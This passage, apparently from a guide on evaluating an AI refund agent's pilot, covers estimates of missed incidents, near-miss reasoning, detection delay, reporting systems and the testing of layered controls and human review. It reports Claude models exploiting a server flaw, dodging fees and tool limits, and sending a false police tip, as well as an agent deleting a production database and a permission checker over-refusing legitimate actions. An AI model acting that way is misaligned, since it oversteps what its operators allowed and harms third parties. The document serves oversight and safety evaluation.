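| | Obvious events | Subtle events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually occurred | 40 | 200 | 240 |
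| Reviewers found | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Log search found | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Expected overlap | 11.25 | 0.75 | 12 |

The shop would see the same three numbers, 40, 30 and 12, and would again estimate 100 events, but it would have missed 182 events rather than the estimated 42. When both searches tend to find the same easy events, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if the people searching the logs mostly skip cases that reviewers already reported. If that reduced the overlap from 12 to 6, the estimate would double to 200.

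The first error is probably more common, so the shop should usually treat the estimate as a minimum. The shop can reduce this error by choosing searches with different weaknesses, such as customer complaints and a program that compares the account opened with the order number. Neither estimate includes events that no available search could find, such as those the agent did not log.

More sources of reports also help. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the reporting systems of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). One system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff provided 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources. Even on the optimistic estimate, the shop's two searches found only 58% of the events.

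### Do near misses predict serious accidents?

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Many safety managers took this ratio to mean that they could predict serious accidents from minor ones, and that reducing minor accidents would prevent serious ones.

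If the wrong-record estimate of 100 is right, the agent would open about 6,700 wrong records a year at the proposed volume. By Heinrich's ratio, these would lead to about 22 serious accidents and 650 minor ones. The ratio would give the same forecast for 6,700 refunds that were nearly $5 too large, though such refunds could hardly cause a serious accident.

The evidence for a universal ratio is poor. In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), the safety engineer Fred Manuele found that the records behind Heinrich's ratio were no longer available. Frank Bird, who studied about 1.75 million accident reports in the 1960s, found a different ratio: 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for each serious injury. Linda Bellamy (2015) analysed about 23,000 workplace accidents in the Netherlands and found that the ratio varied between types of hazard. Falls from roofs, for example,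 are fatal much more often than cuts from hand tools.

Minor and serious accidents can also have different causes. In 2005 a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overflowed with flammable liquid, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its refining processes were safe. Those rates mostly reflected everyday accidents such as slips and falls, and preventing those doesn't make a tower less likely to overflow.

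Heinrich's defenders have a reasonable point about accidents that share a type of hazard. Bellamy concluded that the less severe ones can help explain what causes the severe ones. For the refund agent, opening the wrong record is a plausible step towards leaking bank details, but slightly overpaying a customer is not.

Even closely related near misses don't automatically improve the forecast. Suppose none of the 100 wrong openings led to a leak. By the rule of three, up to 3% of such openings could still lead to one. At 6,700 openings a year, that is about 200 leaks, the same bound the shop already had from its 9,000 clean cases.

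The near misses help once the shop tests the remaining step by itself, as Waymo does when it studies near-collisions as well as crashes. In a copy of its systems, the shop could make the agent open the wrong record 3,000 times and check whether it passes on the bank details. If it never does, the upper bound for that step falls to 1 in 1,000, which corresponds to about 7 leaks a year, or 16 if the pilot actually had 240 wrong openings. Both figures are much lower than 200 but still above the shop's limit of one. The estimate depends on the staged cases resembling real ones, and it covers only leaks that begin with a wrong record.

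### Why a near miss can encourage more risk

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or wait. They all received the same probability that driving would damage the rover, but those who also learned that it had come through earlier storms unharmed were more likely to drive.

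A clean pilot is some evidence of safety, so it can be rational to become more confident after a run of successes. But the participants already knew the probability of damage, so they learned nothing about it from the earlier escapes. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the escapes made the same probability feel less dangerous.

In another experiment, people rated the manager of a spacecraft project who had made several poor decisions. The decisions were the same in each case, but people rated the manager worse when the mission failed than when it succeeded, and about as well when luck saved it as when it succeeded without luck. A committee could make the same mistake about the refund agent by praising the team for a month that had no incidents only because of a mistyped email address.

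The effect depends partly on how people describe the event. Dillon and Tinsley later studied hurricane near misses with Matthew Cronin in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012). People became less cautious when they saw the near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but not when they saw it as one that almost happened. "No customer data reached an outsider" and "only a typing error kept a customer's bank details from a stranger" both describe the bounced email accurately, but the committee should read the second description.

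Most of these decisions were about imaginary situations, so they don't show how strongly a real committee would react. Still, they suggest that the shop should never count a near miss in favour of expansion when luck prevented the harm, and that the team should fix the cause before deciding whether to expand.

### Anthropic's October 2026 report

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a record of lower-severity events of this kind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude models on real websites and systems:

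- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

These events came from tests and internal use, not from a customer pilot, but the problems of finding and counting them are the same.

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of the cases came from a review Anthropic began in July of transcripts, the records of what the models did. Anthropic first examined cybersecurity tests in which internet access should have been off. It then widened the search to other runs where Claude could have reached the internet, looking first for severe incidents and later for milder ones. The review was still going on when Anthropic published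 the report.

#### The false police tip

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. The page contained no description. The model submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty.

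Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. Anthropic attributes most of the other cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. In this case, it thinks the model was only producing example content. Training a model to respect restrictions might do little to prevent incidents like this one, where no restriction covered the action.

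The police site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the centre that vets such information. Anthropic had not planned that safeguard, so for Anthropic the outcome was luck. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it in their records.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and alerted the police on 7 October. Anthropic's note dates the alert to 8 October. The police department called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable" and said that its own safeguards did not make the event less serious.

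#### The response and the missing numbers

Anthropic shut down the testing process that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. A pilot committee would call this reducing the scope while repairing a control.

Anthropic says that, in its tests, new tooling blocked every case in the report. Success against known cases is weak evidence that the tooling will block new ones, as it was for the browser safeguards of November 2025.

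Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal. Rijo points out that it did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts or the share of runs in which the behaviour occurred. The report shows how these failures happen, but not how common they are or whether they are becoming rarer. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that studies AI oversight, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it showed the need for credible outside verification.

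### Detection delay in a short pilot

If a 30-day pilot had begun on the day of the police tip, it would have ended about six weeks before anyone discovered the event. The committee would have received a record with no incidents and might already have expanded the system.

Detection can take even longer. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set from runs that also had internet access. It came across those transcripts while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and in August found a fourth incident in them, dating from January.

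Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Dividing four incidents by 481 million would give a misleading rate, since most of those runs may have had no way to reach the internet.

For the refund agent, a delay reduces the amount of evidence available when the pilot ends. Suppose every leak takes ten days to come to light. On day 30 the shop knows the results of only the first 20 days, or 6,000 cases, and the upper bound rises from 200 leaks a year to 300:

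| Time until a leak comes to light | Cases with known results on day 30 | Upper bound on leaks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 9,000 | 200 |
| 10 days | 6,000 | 300 |
| 25 days | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| 72 days | 0 | No useful bound |

The shop can estimate the delay by recording when each event happened and when someone found it. The average will probably be too short, because events that take months to find are not yet in the log. In a 30-day pilot, nobody can observe a delay of more than 30 days.

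One remedy is for the shop to stop taking new cases on day 30 and decide on day 60, once customers have had time to read their bank statements and complain. This delays the decision by a month but exposes no more customers. The shop could also search the logs every day instead of at the end, to find problems sooner.

A live control can also block an action before it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a control can only respond to what it detects, so the shop would still need to search for events it missed.

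### What makes staff report

The agent's logs can record every action, but someone has to read them. Anthropic had a transcript of the false tip from 18 July and didn't notice it for more than two months. A reviewer who reports something odd the same day can save a long search, but one who approved the refund involved may prefer to keep quiet.

In 1974, a United Airlines crew narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia after misunderstanding when to descend. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to other airlines. About six weeks later, in December, a TWA airliner approaching Washington struck the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board.

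The FAA started a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports. NASA removes details that could identify the reporter before it shares the lessons. A pilot who reports within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, though not for a crime or an accident. The FAA now runs at least eight voluntary programmes of its own for different groups of aviation workers, according to Wei and Heim.

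Protection from punishment has a drawback, because people who are harmed may want someone held accountable. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability well, since the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. They suggest a separate system for each. The shop could promise not to discipline reviewers for honest mistakes they report promptly, while investigating deliberate fraud and compensating customers through other channels.

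Confidential reports are also a poor measure of frequency, because nobody knows what share of events people report. They are mainly useful for showing how things go wrong. To estimate how often things go wrong, the shop needs random audits and a known total number of cases.

The shop is much smaller than an airline industry, so its reviewers may be easy to identify even in anonymous reports. Someone outside the refund project could receive the reports, since the project manager may want a clean record before the vote on expansion. The shop should avoid bonuses for low near-miss counts, because they reward underreporting as much as safety. Reviewers also need a short form, time to fill it in and a reply saying what changed. If they report the surname search three times and the agent keeps using it, they will probably stop reporting it.

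Customers and branch staff should be able to report too. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department where healthcare staff most often identified new incidents, though patients, their families and hospital risk managers also identified some. A customer who receives a stranger's bank details may be the only person who knows about the leak, and the shop will learn of it sooner if the email includes an easy way to report it.

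## Whether the controls work at the proposed scale

The shop discovered the gap in its filter from a single bounced email. Such weaknesses show up in an incident log one at a time, and often late. The shop has to test its controls directly to learn what share of unsafe actions they would stop after expansion.

### Preventing, detecting and repairing harm

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the rules for audits of US public companies. Its *AS 2201*, which covers audits of financial controls, distinguishes preventive controls, which stop errors or fraud from occurring, from detective controls, which find errors or fraud that have already occurred. An AI agent also needs controls that repair damage, such as backups.

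A reviewer who rejects a bad refund before payment prevents a loss, while an auditor who reads last week's payments can only detect it so that the shop can try to reclaim the money. Only controls that act before payment count towards containment, the share of unsafe actions stopped before they take effect. For audits after payment, Srivastava instead reduces the shop's expected loss by the amount it recovers. That works for refunds but not for leaked bank details, which nobody can take back.

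A repair control, such as a backup, can fail together with the system it protects. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the cloud provider kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command deleted both. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the provider later recovered the data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions. PocketOS could have found the weakness by rehearsing a recovery, but only if the rehearsal had assumed the loss of the whole volume.

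### Good design and proven operation

Auditors ask whether a control is well designed and whether it operates effectively. A control is well designed if it would meet its objective when competent people operate it as intended. It operates effectively if it works that way in practice. The shop's filter operated as designed, but it was not designed to handle account numbers with spaces. If a hurried reviewer skips a required check, the operation has failed, though the design may be sound.

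*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a design fault of this kind, found in tests of the automatic permission checkers in three coding agents. These checkers are AI models that approve or block an agent's actions in place of the user. On tasks such as deleting old files, they approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Most of those actions broke rules that nobody had told the checker, such as a rule against deleting a colleague's files.

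When the researchers stated the rules and retested the same actions, the share of actions wrongly approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The added rules matched the answer key, so real users would probably see a smaller improvement. Still, the shop should write down which refunds are forbidden before it tests whether a check can stop them.

Evidence that a control operates as intended is harder to collect than evidence that it is well designed. The PCAOB ranks an auditor's methods from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting records and independently performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough by itself. Testing over a longer period provides more evidence, and a change in transaction volume is a reason to require more evidence. Auditors can't infer that a control works from finding no errors in the accounts. By the same reasoning, a pilot without errors doesn't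 show that the refund agent's controls work, since there may have been little for them to stop.

For the refund agent, the evidence might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence of design | Evidence of operation |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks account numbers | A written rule listing the formats it covers | Dated test records, and logs from the whole pilot |
| Reviewers stop bad refunds | Clear instructions and the power to refuse payment | Logs of each review, and results on known bad refunds |
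| Staff can shut the agent down | A named person with access to an off switch | Timed drills, including one at night |
| The shop can return to manual refunds | A rollback plan and enough trained clerks | A rehearsal with the proposed number of cases |

Logs can show that a control ran on every case, but the shop needs test records to show that it would have stopped a bad case.

The drills should reflect the proposed volume. Suppose a fault makes every refund bad, cases arrive evenly through the day, and staff need four hours to shut the agent down. In the pilot, the agent would pay 50 bad refunds in those four hours, costing $10,000. After expansion it would pay 274, costing $54,800, and the clerks would then have to handle 1,644 cases a day instead of 300.

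Huo and colleagues advise testing the complete workflow in a copy of the production environment and recording how the system recovers from errors. They recommend deliberately causing faults, such as timeouts and unreachable services, but add that current software for building agents rarely makes this easy.

### How much containment the shop needs

An auditor may call a control effective even if it occasionally fails. How often the shop's controls may fail depends on how many unsafe actions they face. Srivastava calculates this with five quantities:

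- N is the number of cases a year, or 365 times the number a day.
- q is the share of cases that are unsafe attempts.
- l is the loss for each unsafe attempt that gets through.
- d is containment, the share of unsafe attempts stopped before they take effect.
- A is the risk limit, in dollars a year.

There are Nq unsafe attempts a year, and a share 1 − d of them get through. The expected yearly loss is therefore Nq(1 − d)l. To keep it within the limit, the shop needs:

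Nq(1 − d)l ≤ A, which gives d ≥ 1 − A/(Nql)

If the right-hand side is negative, the shop needs no containment at all. For the refund agent, q is 1%, l is $200 and A is $300,000:

| Cases a day | Cases a year (N) | Expected yearly loss with no controls (Nql) | Required containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 109,500 | $219,000 | None |
| 1,644 | 600,060 | $1,200,120 | 75% |

Passing the pilot doesn't show that the controls are adequate for expansion, because at 300 cases a day the shop would stay within its limit even if every control failed. After expansion, the agent would make about 6,000 unsafe attempts a year, and the shop's limit would allow only 1,500 to get through. Reviewers could examine only some of the cases and would stop about 31% of unsafe attempts, too few to stay within the limit.

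The result is only as accurate as the estimates of q and l. If 2% of cases were unsafe attempts, the required containment would rise to 87.5%. The formula gives an average, so the shop still needs its separate limit for severe harms.

### Counting seeded cases

The shop can measure containment with seeded cases, which are known bad cases inserted to test whether its controls catch them. For example, it could invent customers who request refunds they aren't owed, and send any refund the controls miss to an account it owns.

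The calculation is similar to the one for a clean pilot. If the true containment is d, the controls catch all n seeded cases with probability d^n. At 90% containment, they would catch 29 out of 29 only 4.7% of the time, so a test with 29 cases and no misses supports containment of at least 90% with 95% confidence. To support 95% containment at the same confidence, the shop needs 59 cases with no misses.

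A miss makes the test longer, as Srivastava shows with the exact formula:

| Containment to support | No misses | 1 miss | 2 misses | 3 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |

The shop could instead wait for real unsafe attempts. If they made up 1% of cases, it would need 7,211 cases, or 24 days of the pilot, for a 95% chance of getting at least 59. It would then have to find any that its controls had missed, which seeding makes unnecessary.

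The team should choose the number of seeded cases before testing starts. If it keeps testing fresh batches of 29 until one batch is clean, a control that contains only 90% of cases has a 38% chance of passing within ten batches.

### Why the lower bound matters

Suppose the shop's controls catch 17 of 20 seeded cases. The best estimate of containment is 85%, which would reduce the expected loss to about $180,000 a year. But the lowest containment compatible with that result at 95% confidence (the lower bound) is about 66%, which would put the loss at over $400,000. If the controls caught 170 of 200, the best estimate would still be 85%, but the lower bound would be about 80%, enough to meet the limit.

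Srivastava credits a control with the lower bound of its tested containment or the containment it was designed to provide, whichever is smaller. The proposal fails if the risk would exceed the limit even with the control working as designed, or even on the most favourable reading of the test. If the design would pass but the test is too small to show it, the result is "insufficient" and the pilot continues. This distinction is useful because a weak test and a weak control need different remedies.

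Good controls can fail small tests when judged by the lower bound. Eleven seeded cases with no misses are enough to support the required 75%, but a control that really stops 90% would pass such a test only 31% of the time. With 59 cases, the shop could allow eight misses, and the same control would pass 87% of the time. Running a larger test is better than relying on the best estimate, which would let weak controls pass by luck.

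NASA's experience is also a reason to measure performance rather than assume it. *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) traced the origins of the crack sizes that NASA assumes certified inspectors can reliably find. Inspectors who rely on these standard sizes don't have to prove their own detection rates. It found that some of the sizes came from undocumented judgement and that an influential 1973 analysis had overstated what inspectors could detect. NASA has used the sizes successfully in many programmes, but for decades it had less evidence for them than engineers may have thought.

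### Layers that fail together

A shop that can't reach 75% containment with one control might add another. Suppose an order check compares each refund with the original order, a history check looks for suspicious customer behaviour, and each stops 60% of bad refunds when tested alone. If their failures were independent, 40% × 40% = 16% of bad refunds would get past both. Containment would be 84%, and the expected loss would be about $192,000 a year.

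But both checks might trust long-standing customers with genuine orders. Out of 1,000 bad refunds, the results could be:

| | Order check stops | Order check misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| History check stops | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| History check misses | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The order check and the history check each stop 60% of all bad refunds, but the history check stops only 30% of those that the order check misses. Together they stop 60% + (40% × 30%) = 72%. The expected loss is about $336,000, which exceeds the shop's limit, although multiplying the two miss rates had put it well below.

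Srivastava therefore does not credit a second check with its catch rate on all cases. The shop must measure the rate on cases the previous check missed, which can take many seeded cases. If the order check stopped 95% of them, the shop would need to seed about 1,180 to get 59 that it missed. It is usually easier to send seeded cases through the whole chain and count how many get past every check.

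*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Chenglin Yang, 2026) measured this dependence on 560 actions that an agent's controls should have blocked. Two AI judges, models that read a proposed action and decide whether to allow it, each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both judges, but 5.2% did. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Different kinds of control may therefore complement each other better than two AI models do.

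Not every rule-based layer is worth adding. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of cases from an area they had not been written for. Extra rules for cloud software reduced the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. None of the tests included an attacker who adapted to the controls, so the combined miss rate might not stay low against a determined fraudster.

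People and AI can also miss the same cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test the company ran before expanding the use of a classifier that approves or blocks its coding agent's actions. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. Only the displayed text was dangerous, so approving it did no harm. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands (89%), and the testers rejected 143 (13.6%).

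The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. If the testers' and classifier's misses had been independent, adding a human approver would have reduced the overall miss rate from 11.0% to 9.5%. With the testers' actual decisions, it would have fallen only to 10.4%. The testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects, but the result shows why the shop can't apply a reviewer's overall catch rate to whatever the software misses.

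### What seeded cases leave out

Seeded cases may be easier to catch than real ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier evaluation in which the same kind of classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, but 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The two sets involved different kinds of misbehaviour, so artificiality may explain only part of the gap. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could have been as high as 28%.

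The shop can base seeded cases on its near misses and successful test attacks, and report results for each type. It should also have outsiders write some cases and keep them secret from the team that builds the controls. Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier against attacks that Apollo shared, Apollo tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one caught.

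Another remedy is to discount the results. NASA engineers face a similar problem because they often test inspectors on artificial cracks. Parker and colleagues describe a "transfer function" that relates an instrument's responses to artificial and natural flaws. The shop could make a crude version. If its controls stop 95% of seeded refund frauds but only 80% of known real ones, it could multiply its seeded results by 80/95, or about 0.84. Even the discounted figure may be too high, because the 80% excludes real frauds that nobody noticed.

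Seeded cases also don't show how common real unsafe attempts are, because the team chooses how many to insert. The shop has to estimate q from random audits and repeat the containment calculation with higher values. If it needs 75% containment on its best estimate and 87.5% if unsafe attempts are twice as common, controls that stop 76% will fall short if unsafe attempts are even slightly more common than estimated.

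Finally, a control that blocks everything would catch every seeded case. Yang and colleagues saw something close to this when they gave one permission checker a stronger model. The checker then missed only 1 of 24 unauthorised actions, down from 10. But the new model had refused every request for a more careful judgement, and the software treated each refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

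The shop can detect this by running the controls on ordinary refund requests and having someone examine the ones they block. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4%. At the shop's proposed volume, that rate would mean blocking about 2,400 honest refunds a year. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on how the shop handles blocked requests, since a customer might tolerate an hour's delay while a clerk checks the case, but not a final refusal.

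### The most profitable design exceeds the limit

Srivastava compares several control designs for the invented refund scenario. Net value is the yearly gain over the current manual process, minus the cost of the controls and the expected loss.

| Design | Containment | Expected yearly loss | Yearly net value | Within the $300,000 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added controls | 0% | $1,200,120 | $1,200,120 | No |
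| Reviewers check 600 cases a day and the rest go unchecked | 31% | $827,820 | $740,220 | No |
| Audit after payment, recovering half of the bad refunds it finds | 0% | $1,013,970 | $992,070 | No |
| Automated checks send suspicious cases to reviewers | 72% | $333,033 | $2,009,787 | No |
| The same checks, at 1,400 cases a day | 72% | $283,605 | $1,711,497 | Yes |
| The same checks, with a $100 refund limit | 72% | $166,517 | $1,576,244 | Yes |
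| Reviewers check every case, at 600 cases a day | 85% | $65,700 | −$21,900 | Yes |

Automated checks at the full proposed volume are the most profitable design, but their expected loss is 11% above the limit. Having reviewers decide on flagged refunds lowers containment, because a bad refund gets through if either the software or the reviewer fails. The checks flag 85% of bad refunds and reviewers reject 85% of those, so containment is about 72%. But this design wrongly blocks only 594 refunds a year, so few honest customers have to wait.

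Reviewing every case at 600 a day has the lowest expected loss but loses $0.10 per case overall. Each case saves $2.00 in other work, costs $1.80 to review and leaves an expected loss of $0.30.

A finance director could reasonably object to rejecting the most profitable design. Cutting the volume to 1,400 cases a day would lower the expected loss by about $49,000 a year but reduce net value, which already accounts for that loss, by about $298,000. Srivastava doesn't allow projected profit to offset a failed risk check. That rule makes sense if the shop set its limit for reasons that profit doesn't capture, such as how much fraud it can absorb in a bad year. If the limit was a guess about what would be profitable, the shop should reconsider it openly before approving the design.

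The shop could also improve the automated checks. If they flagged slightly more than 88% of bad refunds instead of 85%, the design would meet the limit at full volume. At 90%, the expected loss would be about $282,000.

It is hard to prove that a control works when it only just meets the requirement. At 1,400 cases a day, the shop needs 71% containment and the design provides 72%. Catching nine out of nine seeded cases would be enough to pass the test, but a control that stops 72% would catch all nine only about 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the shop would need roughly 5,000 seeded cases. Improving the checks to 90% would leave a similarly narrow margin at full volume.

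With the $100 refund limit, the shop would need only 50% containment, and about 30 seeded cases would give it an 80% chance of passing. The shop would give up more profit than if it cut the volume, but it could realistically show that the controls are good enough. This assumes that the lower limit halves the average loss and doesn't change how people behave. If fraudsters responded by making twice as many requests, the expected loss would return to $333,033.

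## How much human review the system needs

Every added control that Srivastava compares for the refund agent relies on reviewers who catch 85% of the bad refunds they examine. The shop could measure that rate during the pilot, but it also needs to know how much review the proposed volume would require and whether busier reviewers would still catch 85%.

### Measuring the burden

Review burden is the work that a system creates for the people who check it. Five measures describe most of it:

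| Measure | What the shop records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share reviewed | Cases that a person examined before payment | A quick click counts as a review |
| Minutes per case | Time from opening a case to deciding it | Faster work can mean practice or carelessness |
| Overrides | Proposals that reviewers reject or change | A low figure can mean a good agent or inattentive reviewers |
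| Backlog | Cases waiting, and the age of the oldest | It shrinks if staff approve cases unread |
| Errors missed | Bad refunds that reviewers approve | The shop sees only those it finds later |

Override counts are hard to interpret. If 1% of refunds are bad and reviewers catch 85% of them, a team that reads 600 cases a day will reject about five. If tired reviewers start rejecting only two a day, the approval rate rises from 99.2% to 99.7%, and a manager could easily conclude that the agent had improved. The shop can use seeded cases to tell whether the agent has improved or reviewers are missing more bad refunds.

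### Every case, a sample or flagged cases

If people approve every case, no refund goes out until a reviewer has agreed to it. If they review a sample, they examine a random share before payment and the agent pays the rest. If they review flagged cases, software picks out the suspicious requests and the agent pays the others. At the proposed volume of 1,644 cases a day, these arrangements have very different results:

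| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, with current staff | 600 | Backlog grows by 1,044 cases a day |
| Random sample, with current staff | 600 | Contains 31% of bad refunds |
| Random sample, with more staff | 1,451 | Contains 75%, just enough for the risk limit |
| Flagged cases | About 47 | Contains 72%, slightly too little |

For a random sample, containment is the reviewers' recall (the share of bad cases they catch among those they examine) multiplied by the share of cases they examine:

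0.85 × 600 / 1,644 ≈ 31%

Reviewers would have to examine about 1,451 cases a day (1,644 × 0.75 / 0.85) to reach the 75% that the shop's limit requires. Srivastava calculates that the current 600 reviews would keep the shop within its limit only up to about 921 cases a day.

If each review takes four minutes, the current reviews take 40 hours a day, or five people working eight hours each, and 1,451 reviews a day would take about twelve people. At Srivastava's price of $1.80 per review, the yearly cost would rise from $394,200 to about $953,000. Review also halves the average saving per case, from $4 to $2. On these figures, the sampling design would be worth about $88,000 a year once it met the limit, compared with $740,220 for the version that exceeded it.

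Approving every case gives better protection but works only if reviewers can keep up. After 30 days at the proposed volume, 31,320 cases would be waiting, and a customer joining the queue then would wait 52 days. Managers would face pressure to release refunds unread. If they did, the shop would in effect be reviewing a sample, with 31% containment, although its written policy still required approval of every case.

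Reviewers can also fall behind on busy days, even when the average volume is within their capacity. Suppose the shop keeps the volume at 580 cases a day, 20 below capacity, and a sale then brings 900 returns in one day. Reviewers finish that day 300 cases behind and, at 20 extra cases a day, need 15 days to catch up.

Reviewing flagged cases uses people's time much better than reviewing a random sample. If the software flags 85% of bad refunds and 2% of honest ones, reviewers receive about 47 cases a day, of which 14 are bad. A random sample of 600 would contain only six bad refunds. However, reviewers who see only flagged cases never see the bad refunds that the software misses. The shop could also have them read 100 unflagged cases a day, which would contain about one bad refund a week. That is too few to reduce losses much, but over several months it would give the shop some idea of what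 the software misses.

### A low error rate can hide the workload

Flagging saves work only if the software handles most cases itself. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) studied AI models that label security alerts by type of attack. The software acts alone when one label clearly stands out and hands the other alerts to an analyst. Li set a target that the software, acting alone, should mislabel at most 5% of all alerts.

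On one set of alerts, Google's Gemma-2 9B met the target with 3.6%. But it labelled only 9.9% of the alerts itself, and 36.3% of those labels were wrong. The target hid this because it counts errors as a share of all alerts, including those that people handle:

share of all alerts mislabelled automatically = share labelled automatically × error rate among those

For Gemma, this is 9.9% × 36.3%, or 3.6%. A system that sent every alert to people would get the best possible score, zero. If the refund agent sent 90% of its cases to reviewers, they would receive about 1,480 a day, more than twice as many as they can read.

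To fix this, Li also requires the software to decide a minimum share of alerts automatically. If it handles at least 80% of alerts and mislabels at most 5% of all alerts, it must correctly label at least 75% of all alerts by itself, and at most 6.25% of its automatic labels can be wrong. Most of the 18 combinations of model and dataset did much better than Gemma here. On average, the software correctly labelled 83.4% of alerts without help.

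The share of cases sent to reviewers can also jump when the mix of cases changes. Li applied a confidence setting chosen on one dataset to another with a different mix of attacks. Alibaba's Qwen-3 8B then made no wrong automatic labels, but it sent 95.7% of the alerts to people. These were benchmark datasets, but a refund agent could have the same problem. Suppose it sends reviewers 20% of cases in the pilot, or 60 a day. At the proposed volume, that would be 329 a day, which reviewers could manage. If new overseas customers raised the share to 50%, reviewers would receive 822 cases a day, 222 more than they could handle.

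### Why reviewers catch fewer errors

These calculations assume recall stays at 85%. If recall fell to 70%, even 1,451 reviews a day would contain only 62% of bad refunds, and the expected loss would be about $459,000 a year. If it fell below 75%, the shop would exceed its limit even if a person examined every case.

#### Deference to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. Suppose a reviewer reads "Approve: item arrived damaged" before opening the customer's photograph. Agreeing takes a second, while checking properly takes several minutes. If the agent is right 99% of the time, reviewers who just agree will nearly always be right, and they may gradually stop looking for its mistakes.

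The shop could measure how much reviewers defer to the agent by hiding its recommendation in a random half of the seeded cases. If reviewers reject 85% of the bad refunds when they can't see the recommendation and 70% when they can, deference probably accounts for most of the gap. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, although this gives up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

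#### Fatigue from repeated prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. It had put the figure at 93% earlier in the year. Most of the requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem more willing to question a whole plan than one command in a long series.

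Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives more direct evidence. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The automatic classifier's performance didn't change with session length. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since the testers who got through 50 requests could have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also published the results to support making automatic approval the default.

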